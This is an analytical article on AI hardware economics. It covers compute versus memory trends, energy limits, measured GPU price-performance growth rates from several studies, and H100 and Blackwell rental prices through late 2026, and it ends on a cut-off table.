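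Arithmetic speed has still grown faster than memory bandwidth. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that FP16 speed per unit of memory bandwidth grew by 30% a year among NVIDIA's top chips from 2007 to 2025. The P100 could perform about 26 FP16 operations for each byte it fetched from memory. The fastest Blackwell chips can perform about 290, the same as the H100, so the gap at FP16 has stopped widening for now. At FP4, the B300 can perform about 1,800. A program that reuses each number only a few times gets almost none of this extra speed.

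Reading data from memory also takes far more energy than computing with it. Reading one bit takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes about 80, over 500 times as much as the FP16 operation, which takes about 0.15. A chip that had to fetch a new number for every operation would use nearly all its power to move data.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

In 2024 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, comparing 19 teraFLOP/s on the P100 with 20,000 on the B200, the first Blackwell chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the comparison mixes number formats, because the P100 figure is for FP16 and the B200 figure is for FP4 with sparsity. We can split the gain into factors using NVIDIA's transistor counts and approximate clock speeds.

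| Source of the gain | P100 (2016) | B200 (2024) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | 15.3 billion | 208 billion | 13.6 |
| Clock speed | about 1.3 GHz | about 1.85 GHz | 1.4 |
| Matrix units and other design changes | no tensor cores | tensor cores | about 6 |
| Number format | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 |
| Sparsity | none | counts skipped zeros | 2 |

Dense FP16 speed rose 118-fold, from 19 to 2,250 teraFLOP/s. Dividing this increase by 13.6 and 1.4 leaves about 6, which is the third factor. The five factors multiply to roughly 950, slightly below Huang's figure because he used a higher speed for the B200. The split between factors is approximate because the circuits for shorter formats also use transistors.

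Only part of the largest factor reflects cheaper transistors. The B200's transistors are about five times as dense as the P100's, but it also has about 2.6 times as much silicon, which the buyer has to pay for. The factor of two for sparsity only reflects how operations are counted, and the factor of four for number format can't happen again, because another fourfold cut would reduce a 4-bit number to a single bit.

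Gains from matrix units have stalled too. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at dense FP16 but has 2.6 times as many transistors. It therefore does slightly less arithmetic per transistor at this format, and the whole gain came from adding transistors. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that NVIDIA's past growth rates will continue, because shorter formats and multiple dies may soon bring diminishing returns. The breakdown supports their doubt most strongly for number formats. It is weaker evidence against progress in general, since a new design idea could raise performance as tensor cores did after 2017, and nobody could have predicted the tensor-core gain from the trend in 2016.

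### Physical limits on energy

The best-known physical limit on computing is Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

**E = k × T × ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate that outputs 0, for example, leaves no record of which of three possible input pairs produced the 0. The only way around the limit is reversible computing, in which the inputs can be reconstructed from the outputs, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains. Reversible computing requires circuits that recover the energy stored in them instead of releasing it as heat.

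Practical chips will run into other limits long before this one. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors, could become if it remained digital and irreversible. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

**energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

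A reliable switch needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the Landauer minimum, because thermal noise would otherwise flip bits. One estimate uses ranges of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation, with wires 12.5–190 nm long operating at 0.1–0.6 volts. At the middle of these ranges, the wires use about four times as much energy as the transistors. Wire energy is a serious obstacle to further efficiency gains, because capacitance per metre of wire has barely changed since 2007.

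Sampling from all the ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, this leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement over the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

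Among newer chips, the best dense FP16 efficiency in the dataset of Del Sozzo and colleagues is 2.5 × 10¹² operations per joule, about 115 times below the estimated limit for FP16. The B300 now allows a direct comparison at FP4. It performs 14,000 trillion operations per second at 1,100 watts, or about 1.3 × 10¹³ per joule, which is some 370 times below the estimated limit. The two gaps differ because real chips gain much less from shorter numbers than the 16-fold conversion between FP16 and FP4 implies. Both gaps are well within the uncertainty of the original estimate, and either leaves room for many more years of progress.

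### What an energy limit means for price

A limit on energy efficiency sets a minimum electricity cost for a given amount of arithmetic. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Ho and colleagues used, five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price. If the hardware became free but its efficiency stayed the same, the total cost of computing would fall only 11-fold. If efficiency also improved 207-fold, the same arithmetic would need about $15 of electricity, and the total cost could fall about 2,200-fold.

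That figure is an upper limit on progress with conventional chips at a constant electricity price. Hardware costs could easily stop the decline much earlier, because gains in energy efficiency don't by themselves make wafers, memory stacks or packages cheaper. Prices could still fall after efficiency reached its limit if manufacturers kept cutting the cost of chips. Cheaper electricity would also lower the minimum electricity bill. The estimate doesn't cover reversible or analogue machines.

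Reducing energy costs can also raise hardware costs. The most energy-efficient chips would run at very low voltages, where transistors switch slowly, so an operator would need more chips to do the same work in the same time. As long as a chip costs ten times as much as the electricity it uses, buyers have little reason to buy more chips to save electricity.

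## Measured price-performance of GPUs and other AI chips

Estimates published since 2022 put the annual improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar at 26% to 69%. A tenfold improvement takes ten years at the lowest rate and a little over four at the highest. In most of the studies, researchers collect the speeds and prices of many chips, plot speed per dollar on a logarithmic scale against release date, and fit a straight line. Much of the spread in estimates comes from choices they make before fitting the line, such as which chips to include and which number format to use when measuring speed.

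### Trends at 32-bit precision

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two existing collections of GPU data. It dropped cards from before 2006 because it couldn't verify their speeds and because they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs. This left 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, released between 2006 and 2021. The table shows how long their speed per dollar took to double and the equivalent annual growth rate.

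| Group | GPUs | Format | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | FP32 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | FP32 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| Top GPU of each month | 57 | FP32 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| With FP16 speeds | 91 | FP16 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 35% |

The machine-learning group consists of GPUs that researchers used to train well-known AI models. Its price-performance may have grown faster partly because of which GPUs laboratories chose to buy. The older GPUs in the group offered average price-performance for their time, while the newer ones were among the best available. This shift raises the measured trend even if the hardware improves no faster. Epoch AI therefore preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years, and considered anything below two years or above three implausible.

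This was much faster than the 4.4 years Bergal found for FP32 in a 2019 analysis for AI Impacts. Bergal also reported 1.8 years for FP16 with fused operations (a multiplication and an addition in one step), but Epoch AI distrusted that figure because it came from only nine data points.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) added newer chips. Among 33 AI chips with usable prices, FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years (39% growth a year). Some of these chips, such as Google's TPUs, could only be rented, so Epoch AI estimated their prices from Google Cloud's rental prices, assuming that 40% of the rental price was profit.

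The 2023 analysis also showed why FP32 is a poor guide to the cost of AI. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card, had the best FP32 speed per dollar in the dataset. But NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, because it has matrix units whose speed FP32 performance doesn't measure. On average, AI chips with matrix units ran 8 times as fast at FP16 as at FP32, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. The FP32 chart from Our World in Data has the same weakness, although it covers only GPUs used to train large AI models or designed for machine learning.

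### Data-centre chips with matrix units

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT studied only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, because these dominate AI work. Their dataset contains 102 models released from 2007 to 2025. They used the speed of the matrix units wherever a chip had them, and excluded speed gains from sparsity from their main figures. They also analysed the fastest GPU of each year separately, a total of 18 chips.

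Among those 18 chips, FP16 speed grew by 68.7% a year and release price by 22.7%. Dividing the growth factors gives the growth in speed per dollar:

**1.687 ÷ 1.227 = 1.375, or about 37% a year**

The division is valid because both trends are straight lines fitted to the logarithms of figures for the same 18 chips, so the slope for speed per dollar is the difference between the two slopes. The study's other results support it. Across all 68 GPUs with known prices, FP16 speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, and the authors report that the top chips' per-dollar rates were 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points lower, which implies roughly 38% a year for the top chips.

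At FP32, the rate for all 68 chips was 31.3%. Counting sparsity would raise the FP16 rate to 49.7% and the FP32 rate to 39.6%, but only some programs can use sparsity. FP64 speed per dollar, which matters to some scientific users, grew by only 4.9% a year on the GPUs with few FP64 units.

Prices are the weakest part of the data. NVIDIA usually announces no retail price for its best data-centre GPUs, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis. They call such a chip's launch price more of a theoretical notion than a published number.

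Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT found higher FP16 growth rates than Epoch AI had earlier. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found that 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year, compared with 62% in the MIT data. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Epoch AI estimated growth in performance per dollar at 30% a year for both FP16 and FP32. They give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI's dataset covered about 170 devices, including many that few AI developers use. Epoch AI also analysed matrix units separately from ordinary cores, while the MIT group pooled them because they compete for space on the same chip.

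Pooling chips with and without matrix units shows how much more arithmetic a buyer can get for the money. It is less suited to forecasting, because it treats the arrival of matrix units in 2017 as part of a steady trend. The P100 of 2016 had no matrix units and cost $5,700 for 19 teraFLOP/s at FP16, or $300 per teraFLOP/s. Its 2017 successor, the V100, had them and cost $92 per teraFLOP/s, according to Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, a study of whether to store AI-generated images or regenerate them on demand. They price the B200 of 2024 at $40,000 for 2,250 teraFLOP/s, or about $18 per teraFLOP/s. Speed per dollar therefore grew by 42% a year from the P100 to the B200, but by only 26% a year from the V100 to the B200.

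Zheng and colleagues fitted their own trend to Epoch AI's hardware database and found that the price of FP16 speed fell by 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much speed each year, which is growth of 43%, compared with the 30% growth that Epoch AI found. When they used the shortest number format that each chip supports, the price fell by 41% a year, equivalent to growth of 69%.

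### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives the fastest well-known rate of improvement. In one version, GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or 90% a year. The thousandfold gain over eight years that Huang reported in 2024 implies 138% a year. Both figures measure chip speed without accounting for price.

A B200 costs about seven times as much as a P100, so the thousandfold gain in speed is only about a 150-fold gain per dollar. Measured with dense FP16 on both chips, the gain per dollar is only about 17-fold, or the 42% a year calculated above. Huang's law is therefore unsuitable for forecasting the cost of computing, even if it continues to hold for NVIDIA's chips.

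### Weighting chips by spending

Each of these trend lines gives a chip the same weight whether customers bought a thousand or a million. In 2026, Epoch AI used its estimates of chip sales to calculate what the average dollar bought in each quarter:

**performance per dollar = sum of (chip's performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (chip's price × units sold)**

Performance here means bit-operations per second. The average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

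Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Growth sped up because customers changed which chips they bought, as the table shows. The GB200 and GB300 belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the TPU v6e is Google's, and Trainium2 is Amazon's.

| Chip | Latest performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Share of spending, Q2 2024 | Share of spending, Q4 2025 |
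|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.32 | 10% | 0% |
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 70% | 1% |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 0% | 26% |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 0% | 53% |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | under 1% | 2% |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | 0% | 3% |
| Others | 2.42 | 19% | 15% |

Export controls explain part of the flat period. NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with US rules that kept its better chips out of China, and Chinese buyers got about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Between early 2023 and mid-2024, average performance per dollar grew by 5% a year, measured from the first quarter to the last. Without the H20, it would have grown by about 12% a year by the same measure.

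The series contains only one full change of generation, so its growth rate depends heavily on its start and end dates. A forecaster who fitted the line in mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had almost ended. The 36% to 66% interval comes from resampling 12 quarters of data, so it can't reflect how much the next generation will differ from Blackwell.

Using procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's chips could also distort the result, because NVIDIA's prices include a large profit. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from four designers cost about $53 billion in 2025, while its sales series shows about $196 billion of spending on AI chips that year. The two figures differ in coverage, but the gap is wide enough that much of the TPU's lead in the table may come from comparing costs with prices.

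But this has little effect on the growth rate. Fitting the same line to only the NVIDIA chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives growth of 48% a year. Customers spent too little on TPUs and Trainium chips for their low prices to move the trend much. That may change, because outside companies such as Anthropic began buying TPUs in 2026. Epoch AI plans to use the average price that all TPU customers pay, which could make the TPU's performance per dollar appear to fall.

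The number format matters more. Counting bit-operations removes its effect for most chips, but not for the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, whose speed more than doubles from FP8 to FP4. It scores 56,000 trillion bit-operations per second at FP4 and 36,000 trillion at FP8. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the P100's performance, which is much closer to the ratio using the FP4 score (184 times) than the FP8 score (118 times). Refitting the line with the GB300's FP8 score lowers the estimated growth from 49% to about 40% a year. A buyer who can't use FP4 should expect growth closer to 40%.

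### Comparing the estimates

The table puts the main estimates side by side. Every study except Epoch AI's 2026 series gives each chip equal weight.

| Study | Chips | Number format | Price | Inflation adjustment | Weighting | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2022) | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | published price | none stated | equal | 33% |
| Epoch AI (2023) | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 | release price, or estimate from rent | yes | equal | 39% |
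| Epoch AI (server-based) | leading data-centre GPUs | FP16 and FP32 | one-eighth of an eight-GPU server | producer price index | equal | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32, with matrix units | release price | none | equal | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | same 68 | FP16, with matrix units | release price | none | equal | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | fastest GPU of each year (18) | FP16, with matrix units | release price | none | equal | 37% |
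| Zheng and colleagues | data-centre GPUs | FP16, with matrix units | Epoch AI's database | none stated | equal | 43% |
| Zheng and colleagues | same | shortest on each chip | Epoch AI's database | none stated | equal | 69% |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | speed × bits | estimated purchase price; procurement cost for TPUs and Trainium | consumer price index | spending | 49% |

**Chip selection** affects the measured rates, even for groups with similar names. In 2022, Epoch AI defined "top" GPUs as those with the most FP32 speed per dollar in each month, so they were often cheap cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues chose the fastest GPU of each year at any price. The 26% and 37% rates for "top" chips therefore describe different products as well as different number formats.

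**Prices** differ in what they include and whether they reflect discounts. For its server-based estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU NVIDIA server, including the hardware that connects the GPUs, by eight. This raises the price per chip, but it changes the growth rate of price-performance only if the rest of the server becomes a larger or smaller share of the total price. Similarly, a constant 20% discount lowers every price without changing the trend, but if discounts grow over time, list prices understate the growth in price-performance.

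**Inflation** explains a few percentage points of the gap between the MIT estimate and Epoch AI's 49%. US consumer prices rose by roughly 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025, so the MIT estimate of 37% for NVIDIA's fastest chips becomes about 41% in constant dollars.

**Weighting** determines whether the estimate describes the products on offer or the products that people bought. A new chip enters an equally weighted trend on its release date, but it enters Epoch AI's spending-weighted series gradually, as factories produce it and customers switch. The spending-weighted figure is more useful for predicting the total computing power that a given industry budget will buy. It is a poor choice for predicting the best value available in a given year, because a buyer who chooses well can get more computing power per dollar than the average.

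Epoch AI publishes two rates that look inconsistent. *Trends in AI* (2026) gives an improvement of 49% a year since 2023, a doubling time of 1.7 years. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, and says Blackwell continues the pattern. The slower rate describes successive products over more than a decade, while the faster one describes average spending during a three-year period that ended just after a large shift to new chips. For a forecast over ten or twenty years, the longer record is the safer starting point. Its main weakness is that it includes gains from shorter number formats, and Epoch AI thinks chipmakers have already captured most of those gains.

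### One pair of chips in several formats

The table compares the H100 (2022) with the B200 (2024) to show how much the number format affects measured growth in price-performance when everything else stays the same. It uses Epoch AI's 2023 price of $30,000 for the H100 and Zheng and colleagues' price of $40,000 for the B200. All speeds are dense, in teraFLOP/s, and the growth rates assume two years between the chips.

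| Formats compared | H100 speed | B200 speed | Gain in speed per dollar | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both | 989 | 2,250 | 1.7-fold | 31% |
| FP8 on both | 1,979 | 4,500 | 1.7-fold | 31% |
| Shortest on each (FP8, then FP4) | 1,979 | 9,000 | 3.4-fold | 85% |
| FP16, then FP4 | 989 | 9,000 | 6.8-fold | 161% |

In the first row, price-performance rose by a factor of 1.71 over two years, which is the speed ratio (2,250 ÷ 989 = 2.28) divided by the price ratio (40,000 ÷ 30,000 = 1.33). The square root of 1.71 gives growth of 31% a year, which matches the doubling time of about 2.5 years in Epoch AI's overview.

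All the rows are correct. A laboratory that ran its models at FP16 on the H100 and can run them at FP4 on the B200 gets almost seven times as much arithmetic per dollar, but it can switch from FP16 to FP4 only once.

The choice of price also affects growth estimates based on a single pair of chips. FP16 performance per dollar grows 39% a year if the H100 is priced at $34,000, which Epoch AI lists as its release price, but 22% a year if it is priced at the $26,000 that buyers paid in 2025. Fitting a line through dozens of chips reduces this kind of error, provided that the price errors don't trend in one direction over time.

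Comparisons between GPU generations often mix number formats without disclosure. Epoch AI states in its overview that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. The gain is about ninefold when both chips use FP16. The 17-fold figure matches a comparison of FP8 on the H100 with FP16 on the P100, which didn't support FP8. Over the six years between the chips, a ninefold gain is about 43% a year and a 17-fold gain is about 60%.

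### Memory per dollar

Memory has improved far more slowly than arithmetic. For the fastest NVIDIA GPU of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew by 5.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar by 5.6%. At those rates, both take more than 12 years to double. Over the study's 18 years, the trend lines imply that bandwidth per dollar grew about 2.7-fold and FP16 speed per dollar about 300-fold. Across all the GPUs with price data, memory per dollar grew only slightly faster, at 9.0% a year for capacity and 7.8% for bandwidth.

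The memory trends are also less regular than the trend in speed. Release year explains 93% of the variation in the logarithm of FP16 speed per dollar among the top chips, but less than half of the variation for memory. For example, the P100 provided about 128 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for every thousand nominal dollars in 2016, while the H100, at $30,000, provided about 112 six years later.

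The B200 reversed this. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it with 180 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. At $40,000, it provides 200 gigabytes per second per thousand dollars, an improvement of 34% a year over the H100. Memory capacity per dollar grew by 30% a year. Memory kept up with FP16 arithmetic between these two chips, so the figure of 6% a year is a poor prediction for any one generation, but it does show that buyers can't count on memory to follow the trend in speed.

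Slow progress in memory matters most for generating text, especially when few people share a chip or when conversations are long. For every new token, a chip must load the model's parameters and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the text so far, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain in a piece for the cloud company DigitalOcean. Serving many users together doesn't reduce the amount of cache data loaded per user, because each conversation has its own cache, which grows with the conversation's length. An AI agent working through a long task, or a chatbot answering questions about a whole book, can therefore leave most of the arithmetic units idle even on a busy server.

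A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 70 gigabytes at FP8. An H100 can read it at most 48 times a second, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, whatever its peak FLOP/s. The limit for a B200 is 114. Storing the model at FP4 would halve its size and double the B200's limit to about 229 tokens a second, but a trend in bytes per dollar would not show this gain.

Memory bandwidth matters less in training and when a model reads a user's prompt, because the chip processes many tokens at once. Memory capacity can still be a problem in both cases, since a model that doesn't fit on one chip has to run on several with fast connections between them.

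In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of how well chips run trained models, which takes account of limits on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. Both totals include growth in the number of chips, and neither takes account of price, so they don't give a rate of improvement per dollar. But they suggest that FLOP/s recently understated the improvement in hardware for this kind of work, although memory lagged behind arithmetic for most of the previous two decades.

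## Why the rental price of a chip can rise while technology improves

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. Rents for several NVIDIA chips, including old ones, rose through most of 2026, even though the purchase price of a given amount of arithmetic kept falling. The rent depends on the cost of owning a chip, but also on how many are available that month and how much a renter can earn with one.

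### What an owner has to charge

Economists call the yearly cost of owning a durable good its user cost. For a rented chip, it gives the rent at which the owner breaks even:

**break-even rent = [value × (interest rate + expected yearly loss of value) + yearly running costs] ÷ (8,760 × share of hours rented)**

Value is the current market value of the chip and its share of the server. The expected loss is a fraction of that value, and a year has 8,760 hours. Running costs include power, space and staff.

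An H100's purchase price alone comes to about 74 cents an hour, but *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026. Much of the gap comes from the rest of the server. *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* (Hashrate Index) gives a median asking price of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, or $40,555 per GPU.

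The table adds the other costs one at a time. It uses illustrative figures of 10% interest on the chip's average value over four years (half its price), 30 cents an hour for running costs, and 20% idle time.

| Costs included | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Chip alone, $26,000 over four years | 0.74 |
| Whole server, $40,555 per GPU | 1.16 |
| Plus interest | 1.39 |
| Plus power, space and staff | 1.69 |
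| Allowing for 20% idle time | 2.11 |
| Index of completed rentals | 2.74 |

The remaining 63 cents covers the owner's profit, the network between servers and any error in the assumptions. If the chip earned rent for six years instead of four, the break-even rent would be about $1.63.

Expected loss of value has the largest effect on the break-even rent, and nobody can observe it directly. In the first year of a new H100 server, the break-even rent is $0.95 if the owner expects the server to hold its value, $2.40 if the owner expects it to lose a quarter, and $3.85 if half. Faster technical progress can raise the rent owners need today, because they have to recover more of the server's price before better chips arrive.

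These calculations matter most before anyone buys the chip. Once the owner has paid for it, any rent above the running costs is better than none. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a range for the rent when a contract ends. The minimum is what the owner gets by leaving the machine switched off, and the maximum is what it would cost the customer to produce the same hour of computing. This range is wide, and supply and demand determine the rent within it.

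### What the indexes measure

Renters can pay by the hour without a commitment ("on demand") or sign a contract for months or years. They can rent from the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, or from "neoclouds", newer firms that mainly rent out GPUs. The market has no widely established reference price, as CF Benchmarks (2026) wrote when it introduced its own H100 index in July. The existing indexes cover different parts of the market.

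| Index | What it records | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis composite | Posted prices, plus a contract survey for the H100 | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces |
| SemiAnalysis one-year index | Survey answers, checked against transactions | H100 contracts |
| Ornn | Completed transactions only | Spot rentals of several chips |
| October index of completed rentals | Transactions, with more weight on large ones | H100s at neoclouds |
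| October advertised rates | Median of 36 listings from 34 providers | H100s on demand |
| Shanghai Metals Market | Several chips converted to H100 equivalents | China, in yuan, including tax |

The advertised rates had a preliminary median of $3.53 for the week of 12–18 October, 29% above the transaction index of $2.74. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly. Sellers may not find customers at the advertised price, and cheap offers may disappear from the listings first. The transaction index also gives more weight to large rentals, which are often discounted. Both figures are valid, but a forecaster who used one measure for one year and the other for the next could find a trend that doesn't exist.

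Posted prices can also hide a shortage, because a provider can keep listing a price when it has no chips left to rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average that gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. For the H100, this average was $2.81 in December 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Over the same months, the middle half of H100 contract rents rose from $1.45–2.00 to $2.00–2.70, and on-demand H100s sold out.

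The contract figures come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which introduced the public one-year index in 2026. SemiAnalysis polled neoclouds and their customers and checked the answers against transactions, some of which it had helped arrange. The index can therefore include prices that are never published online, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

Rental price indexes also differ in the countries and chips they cover. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) describes a Chinese index that combines the H100 with much less powerful products, including a consumer graphics card and a Huawei chip. Converting its yuan price to dollars would not make it comparable with an American H100 index.

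### Rents from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis has the longest of these series. The table shows its H100 composite and the range of the middle half of contract rents. These contracts most likely have one-year terms.

| Period | Composite ($ per hour) | Contract range ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 3.60 | 1.80–2.10 |
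| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | none listed | 2.10–2.70 |

H100s were scarce in 2023 because demand for AI had jumped faster than NVIDIA could supply chips. Rents then fell for two years, even though demand stayed strong, because supply grew faster. Patel and Nishball (2024) reported in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on neocloud GPUs despite having its own data centres.

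Between late 2023 and October 2025, the composite fell by about 34% a year, so a dollar of rent bought about 53% more computing each year on the same chip. This gain was faster than most measured rates of improvement in new chips, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken the end of a shortage for technical progress.

Rents turned upward in early 2026. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the chief executive of the price-data company Silicon Data reported that on-demand neocloud rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had risen 15–20% since January. NVIDIA released the A100 in 2020, so rents were rising even for chips two generations behind the best. The midpoint of H100 contract rents rose 41% between October 2025 and April 2026.

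Chips with more memory rose much further. Tunguz reports that the B200 went from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour on Ornn's index between early March and late April. His figures put the H200 at about $2.03 and then $3.15. By mid-June it was at $3.47–3.78, according to FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026), a forecast of the H200's rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these rents for 28 November:

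| Chip | Rent ($ per hour) | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | 6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | 9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | 10.85 | −5.7% |

The H200 is in effect an H100 with about 1.8 times the memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth, but it rented for 2.3 times as much. Renters were paying heavily to run large models on fewer chips.

The B200 shows how far rental and purchase prices can diverge. It offers about 1.7 times as much FP16 speed per dollar as the H100 at purchase prices, but offered 30% less at the November rents. Renters who could use FP4 on the B200 got about 41% more speed per dollar than they would have from FP8 on the H100.

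It is uncertain how much the B200's rental price rose. A rise from $4.95 in late April to $9.52 in November would be more than 90%, but Silicon Data found a rise of only 28% between May and November, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The indexes had already disagreed in April, when SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at $3.68. They agree that the price rose, and Silicon Data also found that it rose more for the B200 than for the H100 and A100.

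On its November earnings call, NVIDIA reported that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, at twice the original price. It also said B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026). The Hopper figure is hard to reconcile with ordinary H100 rentals. An H100 contract from 2023 cost about $3 an hour, so renewing it at double the price would cost about $6, twice the chip's rent in November 2026. The figure would fit H200s better, or contracts with unusually low starting prices. NVIDIA also has an interest in showing that its old chips keep their value.

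Tunguz points out that B200 rents tended to jump around the release of major new AI models. Better software can make the same chip more valuable, because each hour of computing then produces something that customers want more. But AI companies release models so often that many price jumps would fall near a release by chance. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that the releases caused the jumps.

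### Why supply responds slowly

A chipmaker needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging for every AI chip, and the customer needs a building with enough power. The scarcest of these limits the number of working chips, so extra wafers don't help if the packaging lines are full. Developers can decide to rent more chips far faster than anyone can add a production line or a power connection.

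Stocks of finished chips are too small to absorb a sudden rise in demand. Cape Fear Advisors put NVIDIA's inventory at about a third of a quarter's worth, and TSMC's finished goods at about two and a half days of shipments. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reports that by September 2026 "GPU supply has gone to zero".

The memory shortage raises rents mainly by limiting how many chips NVIDIA can build. Higher memory prices have a much smaller effect. At the HBM prices TrendForce expects, the 180 gigabytes of memory in a B200 would cost about $2,400 in 2026 and $5,300 in 2027. Spread over four years, the difference is only about eight cents an hour. If NVIDIA raised its price enough to keep its profit margin constant, the increase would be about 31 cents an hour. Both amounts are too small to explain a rent increase of several dollars an hour.

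Temple 8, in *The Architecture of the Future*, argues from an investor's point of view that more expensive memory makes existing chips more valuable, since a B200 bought for $40,000 in late 2025 would cost more to replace a year later. The effect is real, but the extra memory cost is about 7% of the purchase price, and a much better chip could easily reduce the B200's value by more than that.

NVIDIA's margin is much larger. Epoch AI's totals for 2025 imply that very roughly 73% of the price of AI chips was above the cost of components. This gives NVIDIA a lot of room to cut its prices when rents fall. It can also raise them when rents are high and take part of the chip owners' gain. The purchase price in the user-cost formula therefore depends partly on rents, as well as affecting them.

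### The fall in late November

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks, according to a Chinese-language summary, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026).

Other measures show smaller falls. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, collected figures from Ornn and from SemiAnalysis' report on SpaceX, which rents out chips to Anthropic and Google, among others. SemiAnalysis later reported that rental contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10% from October to November (金融界, *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系*, 2026).

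| Rental | Change |
|---|---|
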